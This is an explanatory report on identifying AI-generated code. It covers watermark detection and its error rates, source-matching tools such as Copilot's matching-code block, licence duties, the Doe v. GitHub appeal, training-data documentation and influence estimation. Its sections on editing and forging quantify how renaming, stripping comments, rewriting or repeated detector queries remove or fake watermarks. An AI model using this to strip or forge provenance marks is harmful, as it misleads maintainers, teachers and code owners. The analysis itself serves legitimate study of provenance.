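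Running the detector again on the same file gives the same answer, but testing another program by the same student provides new evidence. With a base rate of 1%, the chance of a real mark would rise from 45% after one flag to about 98% if both programs were flagged. This assumes that the student's programs are either both marked or both unmarked, and that false alarms on the two are independent. If both contain the same stock passage and it happens to score high, the second flag adds almost no evidence.

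Testing a file for several providers' marks raises the chance of a false positive, because each mark needs its own detector. If five detectors each have a false positive rate of 1%, an unmarked file has nearly a 5% chance of triggering at least one.

### What editing does to a mark in code

In early experiments in 2024 on Python code from several models, even minor modifications often reduced the true positive rate to below 50%. The exact figure matters less now because those experiments used the watermarks of the time, but the reason for the drop still applies to many newer methods.

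The 200-token program that illustrated the green-list test had 40 free choices, of which 32 were green, and a z of 3.8 when the detector tested only those choices. More generally, if the detector tests n choices and m of them still carry the mark, each of the m has an 80% chance of being green, and each of the others has a 50% chance. The expected score is then

z = 0.3m / (√n / 2) = 0.6m / √n

An edit can lower the score by reducing m, raising n, or both. The table shows the calculated effect of several ordinary changes on this one program, with a threshold of 2.33. The numbers of affected choices are invented.

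| Change | Choices tested (n) | Choices still marked (m) | Expected z | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 3.8 | about 95% |
| Deleting comments that held 15 choices | 25 | 25 | 3.0 | about 80% |
| Renaming variables, which affects 20 choices | 40 | 20 | 1.9 | about 30% |
| Adding human code with 160 choices | 200 | 40 | 1.7 | about 25% |
| Rewriting everything | 40 | 0 | 0 | about 1% |

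Deleting comments weakens the watermark only moderately here because most of the choices are in the program itself. If 30 of the 40 choices had been in comments, z would have fallen to 1.9. A watermark that depends heavily on comments can therefore score well in tests on fresh output but poorly once a tool strips the comments.

Each new name spoils the test at its own position and at the next one, because the green list at each position depends on the token before it. Methods that use more of the preceding tokens lose more tests. According to Raschka, Claude's software derives its random numbers from the four previous words, so one changed word can spoil up to five tests. If someone changed a quarter of the words at random, about 56% of the tests would survive with a context of one word (0.75²) and only 24% with a context of four (0.75⁵). But a longer context makes the pattern harder to work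 out from samples, and so harder to forge.

Real edits to code are rarely spread at random. Rewriting one function out of ten leaves the watermark in the other nine almost intact, whereas renaming a widely used variable affects the whole file. Reporting survival only by the percentage of tokens changed can hide this difference. Studies are more useful when they report each type of edit separately and check that the edited programs still work.

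Marks in finished code should survive deleted comments and a changed layout, but the tests by Choi and colleagues showed that renaming can destroy them in short files. Neither approach offers much protection when another model rewrites the whole program.

The EU's Code of Practice tries to use contracts to discourage people from removing watermarks. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says that providers must ban watermark removal in their terms of service. Such a ban would be hard to enforce for code, because routine editing and deliberate removal can produce the same file.

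### Files that mix human and AI code

Most working programs contain code from several people and, increasingly, from several tools. When the whole file is tested, human code around a marked program reduces the chance of a flag from about 95% to about 25%, even though every token of the marked program is unchanged (fourth row of the earlier table).

A better approach is to look for marked regions. *TextSeal* (2026) presents a watermark based on the Gumbel-max trick, with a detector that searches several regions of a document and gives more weight to uncertain tokens. It reports stronger detection than SynthID-Text, and confident detection even when a document heavily mixes human and AI text. These results are for language models in general, and regions of code would have to be larger to contain as many uncertain tokens.

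Programs divide naturally into functions, which a tester can check separately, but every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. With 100 unmarked functions and a 1% false positive rate for each, the chance of at least one false flag is 63%. Reducing that chance to about 1% requires a false positive rate of 0.01% per function, which means a z threshold of about 3.7. The 200-token program, with an expected z of 3.8, would pass that threshold only a little more than half the time, and most functions are much shorter.

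A tester can work around this problem by using the version history. Git records which commit last changed each line, so the tester can collect all the lines that one contributor added and test them together. This removes most of the human code without multiplying the number of tests. It works poorly for scattered edits, because the detector needs the words that came before each word the model chose, and someone else may have written some of those or changed them since.

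Even a high-confidence detection can't show what share of a file the model wrote. A high score might come from 50 lines with many free choices or from 500 lines with few. The share of lines also may not be what matters to a maintainer or a teacher, because a person can design an entire program and have a model write the code.

### Forged marks and public detectors

A forger might want to make a rival's contribution to a project that bans AI look AI-generated, or make malicious code appear to come from a particular company's model. With a green-list or tournament watermark, anyone who has the key to detect the mark can also forge it. If Anthropic published its key to let everyone check for Claude's mark, it would also let them add the mark to their own code. This is a good reason to offer a detection service and keep the key secret.

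Even a detection service carries some risk if anyone can use it without limit, because people trying to forge or remove a watermark can check whether each attempt has worked. Rijo reports that OpenAI gives a different reason for keeping its text detector off the public web, "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". OpenAI does let the public check images and audio.

The restriction excludes most of the people who receive text and code, because they are not experts with approved access. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*, reports that Scott Aaronson, who proposed one of the first watermarks of this kind and used to work at OpenAI, was "gratified" that the EU passed its law but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools. A limited service that requires an account, caps the number of checks and reports only confident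 results might be a reasonable compromise. It would give maintainers some usable results while slowing repeated trial and error.

*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) describes a mark that anyone can check but only the provider can create. It relies on a digital signature, which is made with a private key and checked with a public key. The software hides the signature in the text by rejection sampling. It draws a stretch of text, checks whether that stretch matches the next part of the signature, and draws again if it does not. The paper proves that forging the mark requires the private key and that telling marked text from unmarked text requires the public key.

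This method is hard to apply to code. Redrawing doesn't help when the model would write the same thing every time, so the method needs error correction to get past predictable stretches. A common type of digital signature has 512 bits, far too many to fit in a 200-token program with 40 free choices. The method seems better suited to long documents. For code, a provider can put the signature in a separate record, as C2PA does, although people may lose that record.

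No signature can prevent the simplest kind of forgery, which is to use a real mark misleadingly. Someone can have Claude write a function and submit it under another person's name, or have Claude rewrite a colleague's program and present the marked version as the colleague's original. In both cases, the detector correctly reports the mark. The best defence is a dated history of drafts and commits from before the disputed version appeared, and an investigator should ask for one before accepting a positive result.

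A mark may also spread without anyone intending to deceive. When a developer trains a new model on a watermarked model's output, the new model can pick up traces of the pattern. Researchers use this effect to detect such copying, and *TextSeal* lists protection against it in its title as one of the method's purposes. The traces are normally faint, but they are one more reason to say that a marked file probably, not certainly, involves Claude.

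### When the detector finds nothing

Anthropic says Claude's output may have no detectable mark if the model didn't support marking when it produced the text, the passage is too short, or someone has heavily edited it, translated it or mixed it with other writing.

A negative result can lower the chance that a file is AI-written by only a little. Suppose that a project receives 1,000 files. Models wrote 300 of them, but only 100 of those carry the mark that the project can test for. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector flags 80 of the marked files and 9 of the other 900. The 911 unflagged files include 20 marked files and about 198 AI-written files without the mark. An unflagged file therefore has a 24% chance of being AI-written, compared with 30% before the test.

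Even a detector that found every marked file would barely improve on this, because the chance would still be 22%. A project that wants a negative result to be more informative would gain much more from testing for other providers' marks than from a better test for one provider's mark.

If a company allows only one coding tool, knows that the tool marks its output, and tests long files soon after they are written, the absence of a mark is decent evidence that the tool did not write most of a file. A negative result is less useful to an open-source project, where none of these conditions holds.

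### Detectors that judge style

Some detectors need no key and no help from the provider. They look for features more common in AI writing than in human writing. Anthropic mentions Pangram as an example and gives two signs that such tools can use: the word "quietly" and sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y".

Code contains few sentences outside its comments, and its strict grammar, standard idioms and automatic formatters make human and AI programs look alike. The first comparison of commercial and open-source detectors on AI-generated code found that they all performed poorly, as did the style detectors that Lee and colleagues tested. Both studies tested code from older models. Newer models may produce more recognisable patterns, or fewer, so a detector would need to be tested again on each.

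The bigger difference is that a tester can know more about the errors of a watermark test than about those of a style detector. Li Chen and Kim, who set out to design a watermark with explicit error guarantees, point out that the error rates of detectors such as GPTZero and DetectGPT vary with writing style, topic and length. A watermark's key has no connection to how a person writes, so a well-designed test should treat a beginner and an expert alike. A style detector may repeatedly flag a careful student who writes tidy functions with full comments, and a second program by that student would not be independent evidence because it would show the same style.

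Style detectors can examine code from any source, including downloaded models that add no watermark. They might help a researcher estimate how AI use is changing across thousands of projects, where individual errors matter less and a sample of known cases can correct the total. On current evidence, though, they are a poor basis for deciding who wrote a particular file.

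## Finding existing code that a generated passage resembles

Source matching compares finished code with existing code, so it doesn't need a watermark. It can list the projects that contain similar passages, along with any licences it finds, which a programmer can use to start checking whether licence terms apply.

### From a function to a list of matches

Many universities already use source matching to find copied programming homework. Their best-known tool, MOSS, relies on a method called Winnowing, which Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, set out in detail. Applied to the example function `mean_positive`, it works as follows:

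1. The software removes comments and whitespace, so that layout makes no difference. The function becomes a single string of 103 characters:

```
defmean_positive(values):total=0count=0forvinvalues:ifv>0:total+=vcount+=1returntotal/countifcountelse0
```

2. It cuts the string into every possible run of five neighbouring characters. `total+=v` alone gives `total`, `otal+`, `tal+=` and `al+=v`, and the whole function gives 99 overlapping pieces.
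3. It hashes each piece to get a number.
4. From every four neighbouring numbers, it keeps the smallest. On average about two in five survive, and these are the function's fingerprints.
5. It looks up the fingerprints in an index, which lists the files that contain each one. It skips any fingerprint that occurs in more than 0.5% of files and starts with the rarest.
6. It ranks the files it finds. A file's score is the number of fingerprints it shares with the function, divided by the number of different fingerprints in the two together.
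7. It adds the repository, the author and the licence of each file, if it has a record of them.

Step 4 saves space without losing any match long enough to be useful. If two files share eight characters in a row, they share four hashes in a row, so the software keeps the same smallest hash from both.

The ranking favours short files, so a partial match can rank above a complete copy. Suppose the function has 40 fingerprints. A large file with 400 fingerprints, including all 40 from the function, scores 0.1. A small file with 40 fingerprints, only 20 of them shared with the function, scores 0.33.

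### How names and length change the result

Suppose a model reproduces `mean_positive` but renames the running sum from `total` to `result`. Of the 99 pieces, 27 include at least one letter of `total`, so 72 stay the same, which is plenty to find the original. If the model renames `count` too, 44 remain. If it changes every name, including the function's, only seven remain: `=0for`, `else0` and five pieces of `+=1return`. These occur in so much Python code that step 5 would probably skip them, and the search would find nothing.

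The software could instead replace every name with the same placeholder before cutting up the code. Renaming would then no longer hide a copy, but the software would also find more coincidental matches. For example, a function that averages late fees at a library might match `mean_positive` perfectly, even if its author had never seen `mean_positive`.

Setting a minimum match length involves a similar trade-off. The line `count += 1` is eight characters long without its spaces, and a match on it is useless because so many programs contain it. A minimum length excludes such matches but also misses short copies.

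Skipping too many common fingerprints also makes the true source harder to find. When Gurioli and colleagues skipped every fingerprint found in more than 0.1% of files, instead of 0.5%, their system's average score for ranking the true source fell from 71.8% to 32.5%. Raising the threshold to 2% increased the score only to 73.8% and more than doubled the search time.

### GitHub Copilot's matching-code block

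Since June 2022, Copilot has had an option to block suggestions that match existing code. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the option originally applied only to suggestions of at least 150 characters, ignoring whitespace. `mean_positive` would have been too short to check, since it has 133 characters even with its comment.

Copilot now compares a suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. Including the surrounding code may let the search match a function that is too short to check on its own. The index leaves out private repositories and code hosted outside GitHub, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months.

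Users, or the organisations that pay for their accounts, can set Copilot to Block or Allow suggestions that match or nearly match public code. Under Allow, if the user accepts a matching suggestion, Copilot logs the addresses of the matching files and any licence it found. In chat, a link to these details comes with the answer.

According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the agent that carries out tasks on its own does not support the Block setting. Matching code still goes into the project, and the agent's session log highlights it with a link to the original. A company that chose Block to keep other people's code out of its products could easily forget, because of the setting's name, that someone needs to read those logs.

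GitHub reports that typically less than 1% of Copilot's suggestions match existing code. This figure is not a reliable measure of how often Copilot copies, because it includes common code that matches by coincidence and excludes copies that are too short or too heavily changed. In the editor, Copilot also doesn't check code that the user wrote or suggestions that the user altered.

### Amazon's reference tracker

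Amazon Q Developer, the coding assistant from Amazon's cloud business AWS, has a similar log. According to AWS's *Using code references*, the most detailed version shows the exact fragment that matched, its source and licence, and where the user accepted the suggestion. This tracking is on by default in most editors. An administrator can turn off suggestions with references for a whole organisation. Amazon Q always omits such suggestions in AWS Lambda, a service for running small programs.

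AWS stopped accepting new sign-ups for Amazon Q Developer on 15 May 2026 and, according to its *Amazon Q Developer IDE plugins end of support*, will end support for the editor plug-ins on 30 April 2027. It directs users to Kiro, its newer coding tool. Kiro also has a tracker, but it is off by default, according to Kiro's *Code references*. Someone who moves from Amazon Q to Kiro could therefore lose the log without noticing.

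| Tool | What it searches | Minimum match | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | All public repositories on GitHub | About 150 characters, with surrounding code | Under Allow, file addresses and licences; under Block, no suggestion in most products |
| Amazon Q Developer | "Publicly available code", not specified further | Not stated | Licence, source and matching fragment |
| Kiro | "Publicly available code", not specified further | Not stated | A reference log, if the user turns it on |

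Amazon's logs are hard to interpret without these details. An empty log could mean the code is unusual, the index is small or the minimum length is high. AWS described the tracker in CodeWhisperer, an earlier Amazon assistant, as finding similarities to open-source training data, which would be a narrower collection than all public code. The current documentation for both products also refers to the source that the tool "used to generate a recommendation", but similarity alone cannot show what the model used.

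Other companies offer similar checks. Tabnine's *Provenance and Attribution* describes a check that compares code from its chat assistant with publicly visible code on GitHub and names the repository and licence of any matching code.

### Searching the data a model learned from

A match is stronger evidence of copying if it is found in the model's own training data, because it shows that the model could have learned the passage. Searching that data is possible only when the developer makes it available, and the leading companies generally don't.

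OLMoTrace finds the longest passages in a model's answer that occur word for word in its training data. It works with the Allen Institute for AI's openly documented OLMo models. It searches a list of every position in the data, sorted like the entries in a dictionary. Each step halves the remaining range, so searching 4.6 trillion tokens takes only about 42 steps. Gurioli and colleagues report that a whole query takes 4.5 seconds on average.

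Exact matching works poorly when names change. If a model changes `total` to `result`, the single long match in `mean_positive` splits into fragments such as `count += 1`, which appear in thousands of files. Gurioli and colleagues built HybridSourceTracker (HST) to handle such changes better. It uses a small model to convert each file in the collection into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that similar code gets similar numbers. HST converts the generated passage the same way, fetches the 100 closest files and ranks them with Winnowing. If the collection becomes ten times as large, Winnowing alone takes roughly ten times as long, but the time HST needs to fetch the closest files barely grows.

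Gurioli and colleagues tested the methods by searching 100,000 files for fragments taken from those files. A method scored 100% for a fragment if it ranked the true source first, 50% if second, 33% if third, and so on. The table shows the average scores.

| Length of fragment | Typical number of lines | OLMoTrace | Winnowing | HST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 1–2 | 26.1% | 20.4% | 10.5% |
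| 30 tokens | 4 | 39.2% | 68.3% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 6 | 44.3% | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| 120 tokens | 11 | 53.4% | 91.3% | 95.4% |
| 480 tokens | 31 | 67.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |

The length of the passage affects the results far more than the choice between Winnowing and HST. All three methods usually fail on a line or two, but the two that use fingerprints do well on a complete small function.

The test is easier than real use in several ways. Half of the fragments for Winnowing and HST were exact copies. In the other half, the software replaced only words of more than three letters that appeared more than twice, each with a probability of 20%. In `mean_positive`, only `total` and `count` qualify, so there is a 64% chance that nothing would change. Raising the probability to 60% lowered HST's average only from 71.8% to 68.6%, but a model that rewrites a function may also reorder its lines or replace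 a loop. Gurioli and colleagues left out such changes because the resulting code may draw on many sources, so there is no single right answer to score against.

The mild renaming also casts some doubt on the explanation for OLMoTrace's low scores. All its fragments went through the renaming step, but many short ones must have come out unchanged, and exact matching should have found those easily. Part of the gap may be due to something else in the setup, such as how OLMoTrace ranks files that contain the same passage.

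The test also used no model-written code, and its collection held 100,000 files, while real training sets contain billions. A larger collection would contain many more near-copies that could rank above the true source. When HST missed the true source of a long fragment, a language model rated the similarity of the code HST returned instead at 2.6 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.9 for true sources.

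### Asking an assistant where its code came from

A user can also ask the assistant for its sources. Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* with Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Bing Copilot (not GitHub Copilot). Their 278 tasks covered six programming languages, and each had a known solution on the web. After they excluded tasks that produced only trivial code, 175 remained for Bing Copilot and 173 for Gemini. Two people checked each link and judged whether the assistant's code had probably come from it.

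Across the six languages, Bing Copilot gave at least one such link for 115 tasks (66%) and Gemini for 11 (6%). Bing Copilot did best in PHP (84%) and worst in Java (48%). Gemini mostly linked to official documentation, which explains how a language works but rarely contains a complete program to copy. Some links were useless, such as the 23 links to Getty Images, a photo library, in Bing Copilot's answers about Python.

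Both assistants have changed a great deal since then, so the percentages are out of date. The problem may well remain, because such assistants write the code first and look for links afterwards. The links are search results, and the model has no record of where it learned something.

CodeGenLink, an add-on for GitHub Copilot, uses a language model to search the web for pages related to the generated code (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025). It then extracts the code from each page, compares it with the generated code and discards links whose code falls below a similarity threshold that the user sets. It needs no access to the training data.

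In a test on 201 Java and Python tasks, the search returned 541 links, but human judges considered only 43 highly relevant, so most tasks had none. The filter removed most of the other links. When the tool compared the structure of the code and required at least 50% of the generated lines to match, 88% to 90% of the links it showed were right. When it required at least 80%, all of them were right, though this is less impressive given how few good links there were to begin with.

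CodeGenLink found a licence for 240 of the 541 links, and 223 of those licences were correct. The mistakes often came from web pages whose licence covered the text but not the code. Blogs and tutorials frequently had no clear licence.

Models are poor at naming the licence of existing code that their output resembles. LiCoEval, a 2025 benchmark by Xu, Gao and colleagues, tested 14 models. Between 0.88% and 2.01% of the code generated by the top performers was strikingly similar to existing open-source code. Most models failed to give accurate licence information for such code, particularly when it was under a copyleft licence, which requires software built on the code to stay open. A programmer should therefore look up the licence in the repository rather than rely on the model.

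### What a match says about copying

A match can be weak evidence of copying. The example log in GitHub's documentation is for FizzBuzz, a beginners' exercise in which a program counts upwards and replaces multiples of three and five with words. The log lists two matching files, one with no licence that Copilot could identify and one under GPL-3.0, a copyleft licence. Thousands of people have written nearly the same few lines, so the matches don't show that a model took them from either file.

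In the study of Gemini and Bing Copilot, more than a third of the tasks produced only trivial code, meaning code so obvious that something similar could appear on the web by chance. Even people have trouble judging which code is trivial. The judges agreed in 80% of cases, which is only moderately better than chance would give.

Matches on longer passages can mislead too. For one Java task, a web page matched the structure of Bing Copilot's entire answer, but the judges decided that it was not the source because some of the names, values and comments differed. Arbitrary details are much better evidence of a source. In another case, the generated Python contained the web address of a GeeksforGeeks tutorial, and one of the links led to identical code on that site. Programmers working independently might well write the same loop, but they are unlikely to include the same irrelevant address, misspelt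 comment or unusual bug.

If the matching file was published after the model finished training, the model can't have learned the passage from it, and the file may itself be the work of the same model. If the file is older, the model may still have learned the code from another copy or taken it from the user's prompt. For these reasons, Gurioli and colleagues do not treat a match as proof of memorisation or plagiarism. Showing that a particular file affected the output would require influence estimation.

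The absence of a match is also weak evidence. The original may be in a private repository, on another site or in a project that its owner deleted before the last index update. The model may also have translated it from Java to Python. Software can miss even a public source. One tutorial that the judges considered a likely source for a Java answer presented its program in several separate pieces, and the clone detector, which needed at least 20 tokens in a row, found no match. A negative result from Copilot means only that it found no match longer than about 150 characters in public GitHub code, not that the code is original.

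### What the licence requires

Once a programmer has found a plausible source, the next step is to read its licence. The table lists the main duties of anyone who publishes or sells software containing the code.

| Licence of the source | Main duties |
|---|---|
| MIT or BSD | Keep the copyright notice and the licence text |
| Apache 2.0 | As above, mark the files that have changed and pass on any NOTICE file |
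| GPL-3.0 | Release the source of the whole combined program under the GPL |
| CC BY-SA 4.0, used for recent posts on Stack Overflow | Credit the author, say what changed and share adaptations under a compatible licence |
| None found | Get permission from the owner |

The last row surprises many people. Code without a licence is not free to use, because copyright applies automatically and nobody has given permission. The GPL's duty to release source code, on the other hand, does not arise while a company only uses the program internally. (A related licence, the AGPL, extends the duty to modified programs that people use over a network.)

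These duties apply only if the programmer has taken something that copyright protects. Copyright protects the way someone wrote a program but not the underlying method, and it may not protect a few lines that anyone would write in much the same way. `mean_positive` is probably an example of such lines, unlike a distinctive 200-line parser.

If the search finds the same code under several licences, the programmer can't pick the most convenient one, because someone may have copied GPL code into a project and labelled the whole project MIT without the right to do so. The oldest copy is usually the best place to start. If its terms are unacceptable, the safest course is to delete the code and have someone who has not studied it write a replacement from a description of what it should do. Renaming the variables until the warning disappears defeats the search but doesn't resolve the licence problem.

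Attribution takes little work compared with any of this. If the matching code is under the MIT license, a few lines in a text file are enough, and a cautious company may find it easier to add them than to decide whether it has to.

### The lawsuit over Copilot

On 16 September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), the best-known case about generated code. The programmers who sued had published code under open-source licences. Their complaint included examples of Copilot reproducing that code almost word for word without the names, notices and licence terms that came with it.

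The programmers relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to remove or alter "copyright management information" such as an author's name or licence terms. One question on appeal was whether this law applies only to identical copies. The court focused on the words "remove or alter" and held that Copilot, as the programmers described it, creates new works that never contained the information, so there was nothing to remove. Under this reasoning, tearing the title page out of a copied book breaks the rule, but writing a very similar book without a title page does not.

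The ruling is a limited victory for AI companies. The programmers also argued that the defendants removed the information earlier, when they used the code for training, but the court declined to consider this argument because the programmers had forfeited it. The appeal did not cover two claims for breach of contract, which may matter more for attribution because they could test whether a licence's conditions bind a company that trains a model on the code. The appeal also did not involve a claim of ordinary copyright infringement, so the court did not decide whether a near-verbatim copy from Copilot infringes copyright.

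The technology trade group CCIA filed a brief on GitHub's side and supports the outcome, but its *Doe v. Github* (2026) acknowledges that generated code can still lead to liability under copyright law or section 1202. Similarity between generated and existing code can also be circumstantial evidence that someone removed copyright management information.

Under the decision, makers of coding tools do not break this law merely by leaving attribution off output that resembles existing code, at least in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. The decision protects their users much less, because a company that ships a long, distinctive passage from someone else's project could still face an ordinary infringement claim. A reference log that pointed to the source would make it hard for the company to argue that it didn't know where the code came from.

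## Documenting datasets and estimating their influence

A match does not prove that a model learned from a file. Proving it requires either a record of what went into the training data or an experiment on the model. Records take less work and are more reliable, but only the developer can make them, and the developer has to start before training.

### What a dataset citation needs

"Public code from GitHub" is a poor citation, because GitHub's contents change all the time. A usable citation lets a stranger work out whether a particular file was in the dataset. The Stack, a collection of source code for training AI models, is a good example. BigCode, an open research project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, first released it in 2022. A citation of version 1.2 would contain the following:

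| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | The Stack, version 1.2 |
| Collection date | Public GitHub repositories active between January 2015 and March 2022 |
| Filters | 358 programming languages; either the full edition or the one without near-duplicates |
| Licences | 193 permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0 |
| Opt-outs | Removal requests received by 9 February 2023 |
| Persistent identifier | The hash of the exact revision on Hugging Face |

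Version 1.0 of The Stack covered only 30 languages and included code under three licences with mild copyleft terms. Version 1.1 dropped those licences, so whether the dataset contains a library under one of them depends on which version a developer used.

Developers also apply their own filters to datasets, so citing only a dataset's name would wrongly suggest that a model was trained on all of it. SantaCoder, an early BigCode model, was trained on Python, Java and JavaScript files from The Stack that passed further checks, such as a requirement that comments make up between 1% and 80% of the file. *Trained Without My Consent* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) found that 1,866 of 9,409 Python files sampled from The Stack had not been used to train SantaCoder. The Allen Institute for AI reused BigCode's data for OLMo 2 but kept only repositories with at least two stars (GitHub's version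 of a "like"), according to *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026).

### Opting out of The Stack

BigCode lets programmers look up their GitHub username to see which of their repositories are in The Stack and ask for their removal. It also asks users of the dataset to switch to the newest version, so that removals take effect. This is fair to the programmers, but auditors may be unable to download the version that a model was trained on.

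BigCode trained StarCoder, the larger model it released in 2023, on version 1.2. It paid crowd workers to label personal information, such as email addresses and passwords, in sample files, and used the labels to train a tool that removed such information from the rest. It also published a search tool for the training data. Few developers of code models have documented their data this well.

The opt-out cannot change a model that has already been trained, and it identifies code by repository owner rather than author. If Ada contributed `mean_positive` to someone else's project, a search for her username will not find it, and removing her own repositories will leave the function in the dataset. The same is true of copies that other people have pasted into their projects.

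### Keeping the author's name with each line

Closing these gaps requires a record of who wrote each part of a file, and training pipelines normally lose that information when they convert files into tokens. Xue (2026), in *OriginBlame*, presents a tool that preserves it:

1. The developer registers each source file with its authors, licence and year.
2. Whenever the pipeline writes a training record, OriginBlame hashes the record and links the hash to the registered source.
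3. When the pipeline turns the records into tokens and packs them together, OriginBlame stores how many tokens came from each one.
4. If an author withdraws permission, the developer marks that author's entry. A query then lists every record, or every range of tokens, that leads back to the author.

OriginBlame takes authors' names from a source such as Git, rather than working out authorship itself. Git's `blame` command shows who last changed each line.

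Xue tested the tool on the Linux kernel by simulating the withdrawal of code by Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator. In the 1,000 most frequently changed files, deleting whole files would have removed nine times as many lines as deleting only the lines attributed to Torvalds. Across about 44,000 files, the ratio was only 1.3.

Xue ran the line-by-line attribution only on the top 1,000 files and used commit histories for the rest. A commit history cannot show which lines belong to whom, so there was probably little difference left to measure. The drop from 9 to 1.3 therefore does not mean that line-level records matter less in a large dataset.

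The names can also be wrong. The kernel's Git history begins in April 2005, when Torvalds imported all the existing code in one commit. Git therefore credits him with every older line that nobody has changed since, including lines that other people wrote. Similarly, whenever someone reformats a file, Git credits them with the lines they reformatted.

On kernel code, OriginBlame increased storage by at most 6%. It slowed one data-processing framework by 26% to 41% and another by 1% or less. The main obstacle is that a developer cannot add these records to a dataset that has already lost its authors' names.

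A trained model keeps what it learned from someone's lines even after they are deleted from the dataset. Xue also tried "unlearning" (further training to make a model forget chosen material) on a small model that had learned from Wikipedia pages. Before unlearning, the model could complete 76% of the answers it was supposed to forget if given their beginnings. After the stronger of two methods, the figure was between 50% and 88%, depending on the author. A developer who wants to honour a withdrawal fully may have to wait until the next model is trained.

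CodeCommons, a French-led project, aims to supply code for AI training with its development history and licence information attached. It builds on Software Heritage, a public archive of source code and its development history from GitHub and many other sites. The archive gives every file an identifier calculated from its contents, so the identifier stays valid even if the original project disappears. Because the archive also stores commits and their authors, someone with the identifier can look for the commits that contained the file.

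The identifiers work best for whole files. They can include a range of lines, but finding who wrote those lines requires going through the file's history. If a developer removes an email address from a file before training, the cleaned file has a different identifier, so the pipeline needs to store the original identifier too.

### The EU's training-data summary

Most developers publish far less than BigCode. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission released the template for this summary on 24 July 2025. The requirement took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

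The template has three parts. In the first, the provider identifies itself and the model and gives the amount of training data in very broad ranges, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens for text. The second part covers the sources of the data, including large public datasets by name, licensed data, web pages, user data and AI-generated data. For web pages it collected itself, the provider lists the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer. In the third part, the provider explains how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

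A programmer cannot search the summary for `mean_positive`, because it contains no file names, hashes or text from the data. If a provider lists github.com, the function could be in any of many millions of repositories, and the provider may have collected only some of them. The Act deliberately requires a broad summary rather than a technically detailed one, partly to protect trade secrets.

A summary can still help when it names a public dataset. If a provider lists The Stack, Ada can search that dataset for her function. If she finds it, she would know that the provider could have used it, though not whether the provider's own filters removed it.

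### Estimating the influence of one example

Even a complete list of training files does not show which of them affected a particular output. Influence estimation tries to measure this. The influence of a training example is how much the output's probability would change if the developer retrained the model without that example.

The direct way to measure a training example's influence is to retrain the model without it, but this requires a training run for every example. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a check of just 50 examples on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Random differences between training runs can easily hide the effect of one example, so the check used 50 random seeds. For each seed, it trained one model on the full dataset and 50 models that each left out one example, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

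Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- z is the training example, and q is the output to explain.
- L is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a text. A higher loss means a lower probability.
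- ∇L is the gradient, a list with one number per weight. Each number shows how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased.
- H is the Hessian, a table that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
- The raised ᵀ means that the two sides are multiplied entry by entry and added up.

Suppose a model has a single weight, the gradients are −2 for q and −3 for z, and H is 4. Then I is (−2 × −3) / 4 = 1.5. The score is positive because both texts become more probable when the weight increases, so training on z made the model more likely to write q. If H were 40, I would be 0.15, because the other examples would constrain the weight more strongly and removing z would hardly change it.

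The estimated rise in loss is I divided by the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, a score of 1.5 means the loss on q would rise by 0.0015 and the probability of q would fall by about 0.15%.

For a real model, H is too large to store, let alone invert. With a billion weights, it has a billion rows and columns, or 10¹⁸ entries. Researchers therefore use approximations. The crudest, GradSim, leaves H out and compares gradients directly. K-FAC approximates H in smaller blocks, which takes an extra pass through the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues also scale all gradients to the same length, so their scores rank examples but no longer estimate the size of the change.

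The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training large models earlier. The usual mathematical fixes shift the estimate away from the effect of removing an example from the training data. That effect can itself change with the random seed.

### How well the estimates work

Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to check influence functions. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of English, then trained them again without any sentence that contained a particular grammatical pattern or supported a particular fact. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the retrained one got wrong, so the removed sentences must have affected the answers. They then counted how many of the ten training sentences that influence functions ranked highest came from the removed set.

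The share was as high as 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars" (as opposed to "There are all cars"), but at most 30% for "The boy hurt himself" and at most 35% for facts, such as a country's capital. An ordinary keyword search found the right sentences for "himself" every time, but did worse than influence functions on facts and on two of the other three patterns.

These figures also somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the ranking compared each sentence's influence on a correct answer with its influence on a wrong one. A programmer with one generated function has no such pair, and for two of the four patterns the correct answer alone was not enough.

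Other researchers retrain models on random subsets of the data and test whether the influence scores predict the results. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) calls this the linear datamodeling score. It is a fairer test of how examples work together, but all such validation takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports using about 5,700 GPU-hours to validate influence scores on grammar by retraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that, in recent studies of language models, influence estimates were sometimes only weakly related to what happened when researchers changed the data.

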